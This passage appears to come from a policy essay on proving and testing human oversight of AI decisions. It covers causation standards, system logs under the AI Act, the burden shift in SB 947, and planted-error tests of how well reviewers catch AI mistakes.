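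Civil courts in many countries ask whether it is more likely than not that one thing caused another. Statistics alone can meet that standard only if wrong advice at least doubles the risk of an error. In the four medical experiments that Goddard pooled, wrong advice raised the risk by 26%, so it caused only about 21% of the errors people made after receiving it.

Records of the particular case can be more convincing than statistics. If a log shows that a doctor signed a denial in 1.2 seconds without opening the file, it is clear that the doctor did not check it. But the logs that Article 26 covers are those the AI system generates, and they may not record which documents the reviewer opened. They must be kept for at least six months, which may be too short if the mistake is a missed cancer.

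Even a complete record of what a reviewer looked at may not show whether the review was effective. Some students in the life-support simulation opened every reading they needed and still followed the wrong diagnosis. The reviewer's own account is no more reliable, since airline pilots sincerely remembered signs of a fire that had never appeared.

A law can avoid much of this difficulty by regulating the review process instead of the reviewer's state of mind. Under SB 947, once someone shows that an employer used an automated system to make a disciplinary decision, the employer has to prove that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules on review and notice, so the employee does not have to prove what the manager was thinking.

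### What evidence could a regulator demand?

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can show that a reviewer has had training and can override the system. To find out whether the reviewer notices errors, a regulator could require organisations to plant some and report how many their reviewers catch.

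If reviewers caught 88 of 100 planted errors, the regulator could be fairly confident that they would catch at least 80% of similar errors. The organisation should also report how many correct outputs its reviewers rejected. An outside body should choose the errors, since an organisation that sets its own test can make it easy.

A minimum detection rate could, however, ban the safer of two systems. Suppose one system is wrong in 2% of cases and its reviewers catch half of the errors, so 1% of cases end in a mistake. Another is wrong in 0.5% of cases and its reviewers catch a tenth of the errors, so 0.45% of cases end in a mistake. A rule that reviewers must catch at least half of all errors would allow the first system and ban the second, although the first leads to more than twice as many mistakes. A regulator should therefore limit the share of cases that end in a serious mistake, and use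 the detection rate to judge how much protection the reviewers add.

Small organisations would struggle to run such tests. A company that hires 20 people a year cannot plant 100 errors among its applications. The provider could instead run the test with reviewers from many of its customers, using their usual screens and workloads. This would fit the AI Act, which already makes the provider responsible for designing a system that people can oversee effectively. Each deployer would then have to show only that its reviewers had similar training and at least as much time for each case.
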